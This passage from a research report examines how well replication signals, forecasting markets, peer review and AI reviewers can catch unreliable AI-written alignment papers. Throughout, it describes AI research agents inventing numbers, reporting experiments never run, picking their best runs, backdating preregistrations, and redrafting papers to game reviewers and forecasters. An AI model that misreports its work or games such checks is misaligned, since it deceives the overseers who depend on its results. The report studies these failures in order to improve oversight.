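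There is little evidence on whether journal prestige predicts replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy give replication rates of 62% for a set of papers from *Nature* and *Science* and 39% for papers from leading psychology journals, but these rates come from two projects that tested different kinds of study with different methods. Tyner and colleagues found a replication rate of 49%, but they sampled mostly prominent journals, so their result can't show whether papers in obscure journals replicate at a different rate.

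### Open data and preregistration

If authors share their data, other people can find their mistakes, so careful authors might be more willing to share. Boyce and colleagues found a small correlation of 0.15 between open data and replication. For open materials, such as questionnaires and stimuli, the correlation was zero. The main benefit of sharing is that it makes results easier to reproduce. The Center for Open Science reports that the SCORE teams could at least roughly reproduce 91% of papers that came with data and code, compared with 38% of those for which they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

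Preregistration means filing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data. It ought to make results more likely to replicate, because it stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the best one. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, 2023) was the study most often cited as proof. Four laboratories used preregistration, large samples and open methods to produce 16 new findings, and 86% of the attempts to replicate them succeeded.

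*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Its authors had not preregistered the analysis behind their headline claim, although they wrote that they had, and they had chosen some measures after seeing the data. The psychology magazine Spiegeloog had described this criticism that March. Even without these faults, the study could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because all four laboratories combined it with other good practices and there was no comparison group.

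The case for preregistration rests mostly on the reasoning behind it. That reasoning is fairly strong for research agents, which can try far more analyses than a person can. But a reviewer has to know that the agent filed its plan before running the analyses, because an agent that controls its own records could write the plan afterwards.

### Combining the signals into one score

Each signal is weak, and *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that adding them up into a single quality score would work. It compared reproducibility, robustness and replicability across the SCORE papers and found pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because a paper's chance of getting a robustness test depended partly on whether it had reproduced.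 Fields that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on another. Education had the highest replicability (63%) and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability (43%) but a reproducibility rate of 70%.

A single score makes sense if the measures all partly reflect some general quality, as a student's marks in algebra and geometry both reflect mathematical ability. The correlations between the measures here average 0.01, so they have very little in common for a single score to summarize. The average of three completely unrelated measures explains a third of the variation in each, because each one is a third of the average. With the correlations that Abatayo and colleagues found, it would explain about 36%. A paper could get a middling score because it reproduces perfectly but fails on new data, or the reverse, and the reviewer would need to respond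 differently to each.

Abatayo and colleagues also compared the three measures with other possible indicators of credibility. The typical correlation was 0.08, positive or negative, although the strongest reached 0.55. In the terms used earlier, a feature with a correlation of 0.08 separates papers that replicate 54% of the time from papers that replicate 46% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.17. Getting from even odds to 90% confidence would take 14 such features, all favourable and independent, and more in practice because real features overlap. Human forecasters and statistical models can combine weak clues better than a simple sum, but their predictions also correlated only modestly with replication in these data.

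### Machine-learning papers

Machine learning has much less evidence of this kind. The classic study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), describes Edward Raff's attempts to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He worked from each paper's description, without using the authors' code, and counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm most of its claims. He reproduced 63.5% of the papers.

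Raff then tested which features of the papers were associated with success. He succeeded more often with papers that were easy to read, stated their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and needed little computing power, and less often with papers that had more equations. The venue, the length, the number of references and whether the authors had released code made no significant difference. When Raff wrote to authors with questions, he succeeded with 85% of the papers whose authors replied and 4% of those whose authors didn't.

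One person chose all of these papers and judged how readable they were, often after struggling with them, which makes the readability result weaker evidence than it seems. He also asked only whether a competent outsider could rebuild the method from the text and see it work, usually on the same public datasets, which is a narrower question than whether the result is true. A paper could pass that test even if its method does nothing useful on new data.

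*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reached a different conclusion about code. Gundersen and colleagues tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies but dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They at least partly reproduced half of the remaining 22. The rate was 86% for papers with both code and data and 33% for papers with data only. The disagreement with Raff is smaller than it looks, because he deliberately ignored the authors' code, while Gundersen and colleagues ran it. Code makes it much easier to get the same numbers, but it doesn't show that the written description is complete.

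Both studies examined papers written by people. An agent can now state every hyperparameter and write a clear methods section for an experiment that went wrong, so two of Raff's best signals have probably lost much of their value. His finding about helpful authors may still apply in another form. An agent always replies to questions, so a reply alone is no evidence that the result replicates, but a reviewer can ask for a missing log file or an extra run and check what the agent provides.

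### Which signals to use for AI-written alignment papers

Altmejd and colleagues considered what would happen if editors began to rely on features like these. Longer papers replicated less often in their data, so authors could improve their predicted score by cutting pages, and length would gradually stop predicting replication. It would do some good if authors responded by dropping interaction claims or testing them with larger samples. The most useful signals for a reviewer are therefore the ones that an author can improve only by doing better research.

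The p-value, the best single predictor in social science, does badly on this test. A psychologist who wants a smaller p-value generally has to recruit more people, but an agent can ask the model more questions. Suppose it uses 40,000 prompts before training and another 40,000 after, and false answers fall from 38% to 37%. The p-value is about 0.004. But if retraining from a different random start could move the rate by two points in either direction, the drop is within the noise. The p-value reflects only the variation from the choice of prompts, so a reviewer also needs to know how many separate training runs there were.

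Large effects can also fail to replicate. In the second version of the invented honesty paper, false answers fell by half, with a p-value far below one in a million, but the effect almost disappeared on new prompts.

Design features seem more likely to carry over to alignment research. A researcher can compare a model with itself on the same prompts before and after training, much as a psychologist tests the same people in each condition. A paper that tests deception in only one office scenario has the same weakness as a psychology study with one story per condition. An agent could add the before-and-after comparison or more scenarios with little effort, but doing so would improve the experiment. The last column of the table is a judgement by analogy, since none of these studies involved replications of alignment research.

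| Signal | Evidence | How cheaply an AI author can imitate it | Does it carry over to alignment experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small p-value | Correlation of about 0.38 (Altmejd and colleagues) | Very cheaply, with more prompts or more attempts | Only if it reflects separate training runs |
| Large effect | Correlation of 0.21 to 0.26; same direction in cancer biology | Cheaply, by reporting the best of many runs | Probably, if the number of attempts is known |
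| Large sample | −0.02 alone; useful between effects of similar size (Li and colleagues) | Very cheaply for prompts, less so for training runs | Weakly for prompts, better for training runs |
| Simple claim instead of an interaction | 53% replicated, against 20% | Cheaply, by leaving out the failed comparisons | Probably |
| Same participants in every condition | Average score 0.65, against 0.36 (Boyce and colleagues) | Cheaply, but only by improving the design | Plausibly, as the same prompts before and after training |
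| Several versions of the test material | Average score 0.59, against 0.36 | Fairly cheaply, though near-copies can pass as variety | Probably |
| Many citations | None, or slightly negative | Cheaply, if its papers cite one another | No, and new papers have none |
| Prestigious journal or university | No clear association | By submitting many papers and announcing the successes | No good reason to think so |
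| Author's record | Positive, but from a disputed text-based model (Wu and colleagues) | Hard at first, as a new agent has no record | Perhaps, if someone has checked the agent's earlier work |
| Media attention | Negative, from the same model | Cheaply, through publicity | Unclear |
| Open data and code | Correlation of 0.15 for data; much higher reproducibility | Cheap to post, harder to fake once someone runs it | Yes for reproducibility, weakly for replication |
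| Preregistration | No reliable estimate; the main study was withdrawn | Cheaply, unless someone else holds the dated plan | Plausibly, especially for agents that try many versions |
| Clear methods with all settings stated | Strong in Raff's 255 papers | Almost free | Less than it used to |

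## How well people and machines forecast replication

Each feature in the table above is weak evidence by itself. An expert who reads the whole paper can weigh several of them together, along with her knowledge of the subject, and a program might learn to do the same. Since 2012, researchers have asked people, and later programs, to predict which results will replicate, and then compared the predictions with the replication results.

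### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is accuracy. A forecast counts as correct if it gave more than 50% to a paper that replicated or less than 50% to one that didn't. This ignores how confident the forecast was, so 51% counts the same as 99%.

The Brier score uses the exact probability forecast for each paper. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the paper replicated, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the papers. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the paper replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

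A good forecaster needs calibration, which means that of the papers she rates at 80%, about 80% replicate. She also needs resolution, which means that the papers she rates highly replicate more often than the ones she rates poorly. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of the papers replicate.

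Take ten papers, of which five replicate. Group A contains four that replicate and one that doesn't, and group B contains one that replicates and four that don't. Three people forecast the results:

| Forecaster | Forecast for group A | Forecast for group B | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Well calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
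| Too optimistic | 90% | 60% | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.245 |

Each group's replication rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so a forecaster who tells the groups apart gets a resolution of 0.3², or 0.09. The optimist's calibration error, which is the average of (0.9 − 0.8)² and (0.6 − 0.2)², cancels nearly all of that. Once some outcomes are known, a reader can easily correct for her error by treating her 90% as 80% and her 60% as 20%. The undecided forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the papers apart, so no similar correction would help.

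AUC (area under the curve) measures only how well the forecasts rank the papers. It is the chance that a paper that replicated got a higher forecast than one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the optimist and the well-calibrated forecaster both get 0.8.

### Discussion groups and markets

Two teams collected human forecasts for SCORE. One of them, the repliCATS project, used discussion groups, usually of four to seven people. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Working alone, each person reads the paper under assessment and writes down the lowest and highest plausible chances that the claim will replicate, and a best estimate. The group then sees and discusses everyone's numbers and reasons. Each person makes a second estimate in private, and a formula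 combines these into one forecast. Members don't have to agree, so a well-informed dissenter can keep a different estimate from a confident majority. In workshops, groups took less than half an hour per claim on average.

The other team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) explains how such markets worked in four earlier replication projects. Traders receive tokens and use them to buy contracts that pay one token if a result replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Software sets the price, raising it when people buy and lowering it when they sell. A trader who thinks a result has a 60% chance of replicating expects to make 0.20 tokens on each contract she buys at 0.40, and her purchases push the price towards her estimate. The closing price is the market's forecast. Afterwards the organisers exchange the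 tokens for money.

A market needs outcomes to pay out on, and SCORE could replicate only a small part of its 3,000 claims. The team's plan, *Replication Markets* (2020), therefore added peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers compare with other people's. This gives forecasters a reason to make an effort even on claims that won't be replicated. But it can't penalise a mistake that everyone makes, and shared mistakes are the danger with hard-to-supervise tasks.

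*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) checked forecasts from markets and discussion groups against 37 replications. The markets had a median accuracy of 73% and the discussion groups 68%, and both had a median AUC of 0.76. The more widely reported figures, 76% for the markets and 78% for the groups, are the best accuracies rather than the medians.

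Those best figures overstate accuracy. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset includes 38 formulas for combining a group's estimates, and their accuracy ranged from 59% to 78%. Picking the top of that range after seeing the outcomes is like an agent reporting the best of its runs. The sample is also only 37 papers, so 76% means 28 correct and 78% means 29, a difference of one paper between the two methods. The markets' median of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 85%.

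An accuracy of 78% is an average over all of a group's predictions, so a paper that the group expects to replicate may have a higher or lower chance of doing so. Gordon and colleagues pooled forecasts from earlier markets on 103 findings and found the markets right 73% of the time. Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Only 3 of the 31 findings that closed below 0.50 replicated, while about a third of the findings that traders expected to replicate did not. The traders were too optimistic overall, with an average price of 0.63 when 49% of the findings replicated. Some of the replications may have been too small to detect a real effect, which would make the optimism look worse than it was.

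In an earlier trial, the repliCATS method was 84% accurate on 25 claims. However, the replications were already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected that some participants knew the results. The same problem affects any test of a language model on replications published before its training ended.

It isn't clear how much expertise the method requires. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* found no significant difference in accuracy between groups of beginners and groups of experienced forecasters who judged claims from COVID-19 preprints.

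### Programs that forecast from the paper

People can't spend half an hour discussing every paper an agent writes, so a program that could forecast replication as well as they do would be useful. Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, seemed to have one. They trained a model on the text of papers with known replication outcomes and reported accuracies between 0.65 and 0.78 on papers it had not seen. An earlier talk on the project, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019), reported a training set of 96 studies and a test set of 317.

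An accuracy of 0.65 is hard to interpret without the base rate. In the large psychology replication project that Gordon and colleagues include in their data, 36% of results replicated, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right 64% of the time. As described above, the later model by Wu, Yang and Uzzi also had the problem that its estimates tracked language style.

SCORE's own programs did worse. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested three systems, whose methods included simulated markets, lists of paper features, and maps of how a paper's claims and arguments fit together. None could tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

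One likely reason is that the teams designed their systems to predict the experts' forecasts, because SCORE had those for thousands of claims but had far fewer replication outcomes. The systems reproduced the general spread of the experts' scores moderately well, but a system can do that and still give the high scores to the wrong papers. Even a system that predicted the experts' scores perfectly would have been right only about as often as the experts.

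*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which people and programs traded together on whether studies would replicate. Each program represented one of 402 past replications and bought contracts predicting the same outcome for papers that resembled the replicated study on 41 features, such as the statistics and the publication venue. The test used 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields.

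Without human traders, the programs priced all 30 claims above 0.50, in effect predicting that every one would replicate. Seventeen did, so the programs were right 57% of the time. The average price was 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that didn't, so the prices barely distinguished the two groups. Adding human traders reduced the average error in four of the six fields, which Chakravorti and colleagues see as support for hybrid markets. But the hybrid markets predicted only 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly. Markets with only human traders, which covered just three of the fields, had by far the smallest error in psychology and the largest in sociology. Five claims per field are too few to show which kind of market is best.

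### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched an open competition to predict replication outcomes, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past outcomes for training, then predicted new, unpublished ones. For each new claim, they had the article's details, the sentence stating the result and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models and agents. Each team could submit three sets of forecasts per round, and the Center counted only the best, so the published scores slightly overstate the teams' accuracy.

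| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of all claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replicated among the top-rated fifth | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replicated among the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, all ten teams would have done better by answering 50% to every question, though they beat random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average. Before the second round, the Center released the first round's outcomes for training. According to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the median AUC then rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The new data probably helped because they came from the same programme as the test claims, but seven new teams also joined, so the cause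 of the improvement is uncertain.

Resolution held up fairly well in the third round. The top-rated claims still replicated about twice as often as the bottom-rated ones. But calibration got worse, and the claims teams were most confident about replicated much less often than forecast.

The Center for Open Science offers several explanations. The teams had learned from rounds in which a little over half of the claims replicated, so they may have expected a similar rate, but the actual rate was almost ten points lower. The outcomes also came from a different source, a project on health behaviour. And 41 claims are too few to measure calibration well.

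The change in the base rate can't explain much of the loss in accuracy by itself. If a forecaster is otherwise well calibrated but sets every forecast ten percentage points too high, her Brier score rises by only 0.1², or 0.01. The overconfidence about top-rated claims seems to matter more. A reviewer who applies a forecaster trained on psychology to alignment papers should expect both the base rate and the subject to change at least as much.

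After the second round, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way to evaluate research. Nosek told The New York Times (2026) in April that AI was picking up some signal but would have to get "a lot more accurate" before anyone used it alone.

### A forecast from the p-value alone

Vu and Faridani forecast replication from a finding's p-value, without reading the paper. Their measure, predictive power, is the probability that a randomly chosen published finding with a given p-value will be significant again, in the same direction, in a replication of the same size.

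The calculation starts from the *z*-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A *z*-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The original and replication results each combine the same true effect with separate random error. The calculation is difficult because nobody knows the true effect.

The simplest approach is to assume that every size of true effect was equally likely before the study, which statisticians call a flat prior. Then the best guess at the true effect is the observed one, give or take one standard error. The replication adds an independent error of the same size, and together they have a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the replication is significant is therefore

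P = Φ((*z* − 1.96) / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. If the original *z* was 2, this gives Φ(0.03), or about 51%. If it was 3.3, a p-value of about 0.001, it gives Φ(0.95), or 83%. So even if nothing went wrong, a result that only just reached significance would be close to a coin toss in an equal-sized replication.

The real odds are worse:

| Original p-value | Flat prior | Vu and Faridani's estimates across three fields |
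|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 10–25% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 23–40% |
| 0.005 | 73% | 33–46% |

The flat prior is too optimistic because it assumes huge effects are as likely as tiny ones, when many true effects are small. A result that just reaches significance is therefore often a small effect that chance made look larger. Vu and Faridani replace the flat prior with an estimate of how large true effects are in each field.

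Publication bias, the preference of journals for significant results, doesn't change the odds that a result will replicate once you know its p-value. A journal that selects papers by p-value is as likely to publish a lucky result with a p-value of 0.04 as a result with the same p-value and a large true effect. Publication bias does fill journals with lucky results, so anyone who takes published effects at face value will overestimate them. Vu and Faridani have to correct for this bias when they estimate the range of true effects.

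That argument assumes each p-value comes from a single attempt. If an agent reports only the best of many runs, the chance of replication is lower than even the figures in the last column.

Vu and Faridani compared their forecasts with market prices for 70 findings, after adjusting for the size of the actual replications. Predictive power had a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets. It did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226) and worse in general social science (0.217 against 0.190), and the two tied in psychology. The overall difference of 0.004 is too small to show which is more accurate. It is surprising that one statistic did as well as traders who had the papers and the replication plans. Either the original statistics contain most of the useful information, or experts aren't very good at using the rest. Both explanations are worrying for AI-written papers, because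 an agent can get a small p-value with so little effort.

### Choosing which papers to check

None of these forecasts is good enough to replace a replication. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, and concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its outcome.

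Forecasts can still help a reviewer decide what to check first. Suppose she has 100 papers and can rerun 20 of them. If 54 would fail, as in the third round of the challenge, a random 20 should include about 11 failures. The 20 lowest-rated papers should include about 14, if the forecasts are as good as they were in that round. This use of forecasts depends only on their resolution, so bad calibration does little harm.

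The top-rated papers in that round still failed to replicate 39% of the time. Before a company relies on a result as evidence that a model is safe to release, someone should rerun the experiment, regardless of the paper's score.

Resolution also seems harder than calibration to carry over to a new subject. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave language models scientific evidence and asked how likely various hypotheses were. Without extra training, the models ranked hypotheses better than chance but gave poor probabilities. Training them to minimise a score like the Brier score improved both. In a different field, the models kept the improvement in calibration but not the improvement in ranking. A forecaster trained on other sciences might therefore give sensible-looking probabilities for alignment papers without distinguishing the wrong ones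 from the right ones.

Forecasting is also harder when the people or agents writing the papers know about the forecaster. Yang and colleagues suggest using their model both to choose studies for replication and to give authors feedback before they submit. The second use undermines the first, because an agent could redraft a paper, without changing the experiment, until the model scored it highly.

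Forecasts based on a paper's text are the easiest for an AI agent to game. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues found in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science* that a study's wording helps predict whether it replicates, even after accounting for its design, results and authors. That may be because people write differently when they doubt a result, and an agent can remove those signs of doubt without addressing the cause. Forecasts based on statistics are harder to game by changing the wording, but an agent can still do it by rerunning an experiment until the statistics look strong. Keeping the forecaster private would slow this down, though agents could still learn from which of their papers passed.

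All of the tests above used papers whose authors had no such forecaster to optimize for. To find out whether a forecaster still works on agents' papers, a reviewer would have to rerun the experiments from a random sample of them, including papers with high scores. Rerunning only the low-scoring papers would not show how many of the high-scoring ones were wrong.

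## What peer review and AI reviewers can and cannot filter

A peer reviewer reads a paper before publication and recommends whether a journal or conference should accept it. The recommendation depends on whether the work seems correct and whether it is clear, new and important, so the job is broader than a forecaster's, which is only to estimate how likely a result is to hold up. Most peer review in machine learning happens at a few large conferences. One of them, NeurIPS, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews the paper.

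### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large:

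| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. That rate is low partly because most submissions fail and the committees agreed on many rejections. Of their 401 acceptances, 203 (51%) were of papers that the other committee rejected. If both had picked papers at random at the same rate, that share would have been 77%. In 2014 the actual share was also about half.

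Stricter selection would not have helped. When the two committees chose papers to highlight as talks, one picked 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had handled the disputed papers why the two committees disagreed, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a faulty method or nearly identical earlier work. The experiment may slightly overstate the disagreement, because some authors replied properly only to the reviewers who had given them higher scores.

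Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, is opinion that other reviewers of the same paper don't share. They also compared the scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, there was almost no correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, the ones with higher scores got more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. However, this finding is about influence, since citations are weak evidence of whether a result is true.

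### What reviewers are not asked to check

In its current guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported and its methods appropriate, but doesn't ask them to rerun the experiments. Reviewers of theory papers should examine the core arguments but are "not expected to verify every line". NeurIPS encourages authors to upload their code as supplementary material but doesn't require reviewers to read that material.

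The 2021 review form also allowed reviewers to assess a paper without carefully checking the mathematics or other details. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where a 3, "fairly confident", meant that they had not carefully checked these details and only a 5 meant that they had.

A good reviewer of the hypothetical paper on honesty could notice that it never mentions refusals and ask the agent to report them. But she could not tell from the text that the agent had misreported its training data or left out its failed attempts. Conferences have mostly trusted authors on these points.

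### The AI Scientist at a workshop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) reports the best-known test of peer review on AI-written papers. The system it describes, The AI Scientist, is from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It uses existing language models to propose ideas and discard any that look too much like published work. It then writes and runs code, trying many versions of an experiment and building on the most promising, and writes up the results as a conference paper.

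With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned from the start. The other two scored below the threshold. The team's own researchers judged that one of the three was good enough for a workshop and that none was good enough for the main conference.

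The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so acceptance there is limited evidence that a paper is sound. If half of 100 submissions are sound, a workshop that accepts 70 must accept at least 20 unsound ones, and an accepted paper has at most a 71% chance of being sound. Submitting three papers also raised the chance of getting at least one accepted. If each had an independent 30% chance, that chance would be 66%. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider says a mediocre graduate student could do as well.

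The team also selected what to submit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the same paper, reports that several team members read many AI-written papers to choose the three and checked that the code did what the papers described. Lu and colleagues point out that the three papers would have been identical without this filtering, which only saved money. Even so, the acceptance rate applies to papers that people had already checked in a way that reviewers normally don't.

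That check was probably important. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent test of The AI Scientist by Beel and others, in which five of twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven papers from the rest contained wrong or invented numbers.

At least Lu and colleagues reported all three results and submitted to no other venue. Other companies have also announced acceptances. According to Scientific American, Intology said that a leading language-processing conference had accepted a paper by its system, and that people had verified the results and corresponded with reviewers. The Autoscience Institute told the magazine that its system had got papers into ICLR workshops before The AI Scientist did. Such announcements mean little without a count of the papers that failed, because papers are cheap to produce.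 Jeff Clune, one of Lu's co-authors, put the cost at around $140 each.

### How an AI reviewer works

The AI Scientist has its own AI reviewer, called the Automated Reviewer. Yamada and colleagues describe how it gets from a paper to a decision:

1. A language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) receives the paper's PDF and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, with an instruction to act as a reviewer for a prestigious conference.
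2. It fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, as well as scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality.
3. It does this five times independently.
4. The model then takes the role of the senior reviewer who oversees a paper, reads the five reviews and decides whether to accept.

To validate the Automated Reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's decisions on real papers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ICLR's accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of ICLR's rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything gets 50%. The Automated Reviewer got 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. When two NeurIPS committees judge the same papers, one predicts the other's decisions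 with a balanced accuracy of 66%, so Lu and colleagues describe their reviewer as comparable to people.

But the two get to 66% by making opposite mistakes:

| | NeurIPS committee, judged against the other committee | Automated Reviewer, judged against ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that it accepts | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
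| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 1.6 | 2.8 |

(The human figures leave out papers that the authors withdrew. As Yamada and colleagues say, the comparison is inexact, because the two conferences had different submissions.)

Human committees reject many papers that another committee would accept. The Automated Reviewer accepts more than half of the papers that people rejected. At a conference that accepts 32 of every 100 papers, it would accept about 62, including 35 that the conference rejected. The conference would have accepted 43% of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted, only 11 percentage points above its overall acceptance rate. The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more useful, since the conference would also have rejected 86% of those papers.

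### Why matching past decisions isn't enough

Suppose a committee is right about 85% of papers. A reviewer who was right about every paper would agree with the committee 85% of the time, while one who reproduced all its mistakes would agree 100% of the time and look better. Cortes and Lawrence give a similar example, in which two committees both choose papers by counting the references and so make decisions that are perfectly consistent but not correct.

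Past decisions also come from a different population of papers, those written by people. Suppose 1% of these papers report an experiment that nobody ran. An AI reviewer could accept all of them and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy in validation, too little for anyone to notice. If 30% of an agent's papers had the same fault, failing to catch it would be the reviewer's most important flaw.

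Lu and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced by newer language models. They take this as evidence that the quality of AI-generated research is improving. It probably is, but newer models also write better, and a score based on the manuscript reflects both the research and the writing.

### Tests that separate the score from the substance

BadScientist, a 2026 study by Jiang and others, tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers with no substance. Agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and Liu and colleagues report that the AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers. That is the highest rate, not the average, and the study set out to deceive the reviewers. More worryingly, some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance.

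The opposite test keeps the substance fixed and changes the presentation. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Li and others, which found that rewriting a paper's rhetoric can change an AI reviewer's score even when the reported content stays the same. Some change would be fair, because conferences ask reviewers to assess clarity. But the rewrite doesn't strengthen the evidence, so a higher overall score is no reason to believe the result.

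The most detailed evidence comes from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which three coding agents wrote 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science for about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025. By this measure, the agent's papers seem about as good as the human ones.

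However, the Stanford reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR submissions. Human reviewers had scored the two groups 1.52 points apart, but the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 apart. Given how much its scores vary, it would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 60% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also read its reviews and judged that it had in effect accepted 52% of the rejected papers, the same share as the Automated Reviewer did.

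Then they had the agents review all 117 papers again, this time with access to the code and logs, and checked the papers against those records themselves:

| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match the code or results | Papers with fake or faulty references | Papers with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
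| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

All three averages fell, but the second set of reviews also used different models and instructions, so access to the records may not explain the whole drop. The comparison between agents is more informative. When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers scored half a point higher than Codex's, even though Claude Code's were about six times as likely to contradict their own code or results. Codex often described its experiments as pilot studies and reported them accurately. When reviewers also had the records, the two agents scored almost the same. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

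### When AI reviewers agree with each other

One way to check an unreliable AI reviewer is to see whether others agree with it. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had several AI models review 75 papers from five AI research systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the papers in nearly the same order (correlation 0.907), but GPT-5.4 agreed much less with each of them (about 0.32). Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat the agreement between Gemini and Claude as validation of AI reviewing and suggest that GPT-5.4 was applying different criteria.

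That reading is generous. No people reviewed the papers and nobody reran the experiments, so the reviewer that disagreed could have been right. Some of the agreement may also arise because papers from one system, FARS, are easy to tell from the rest. Gemini and Claude both gave FARS papers an average of 2.47 out of 5, more than twice the average of the next-best system, so two reviewers who could recognise a FARS paper and little else would agree quite well.

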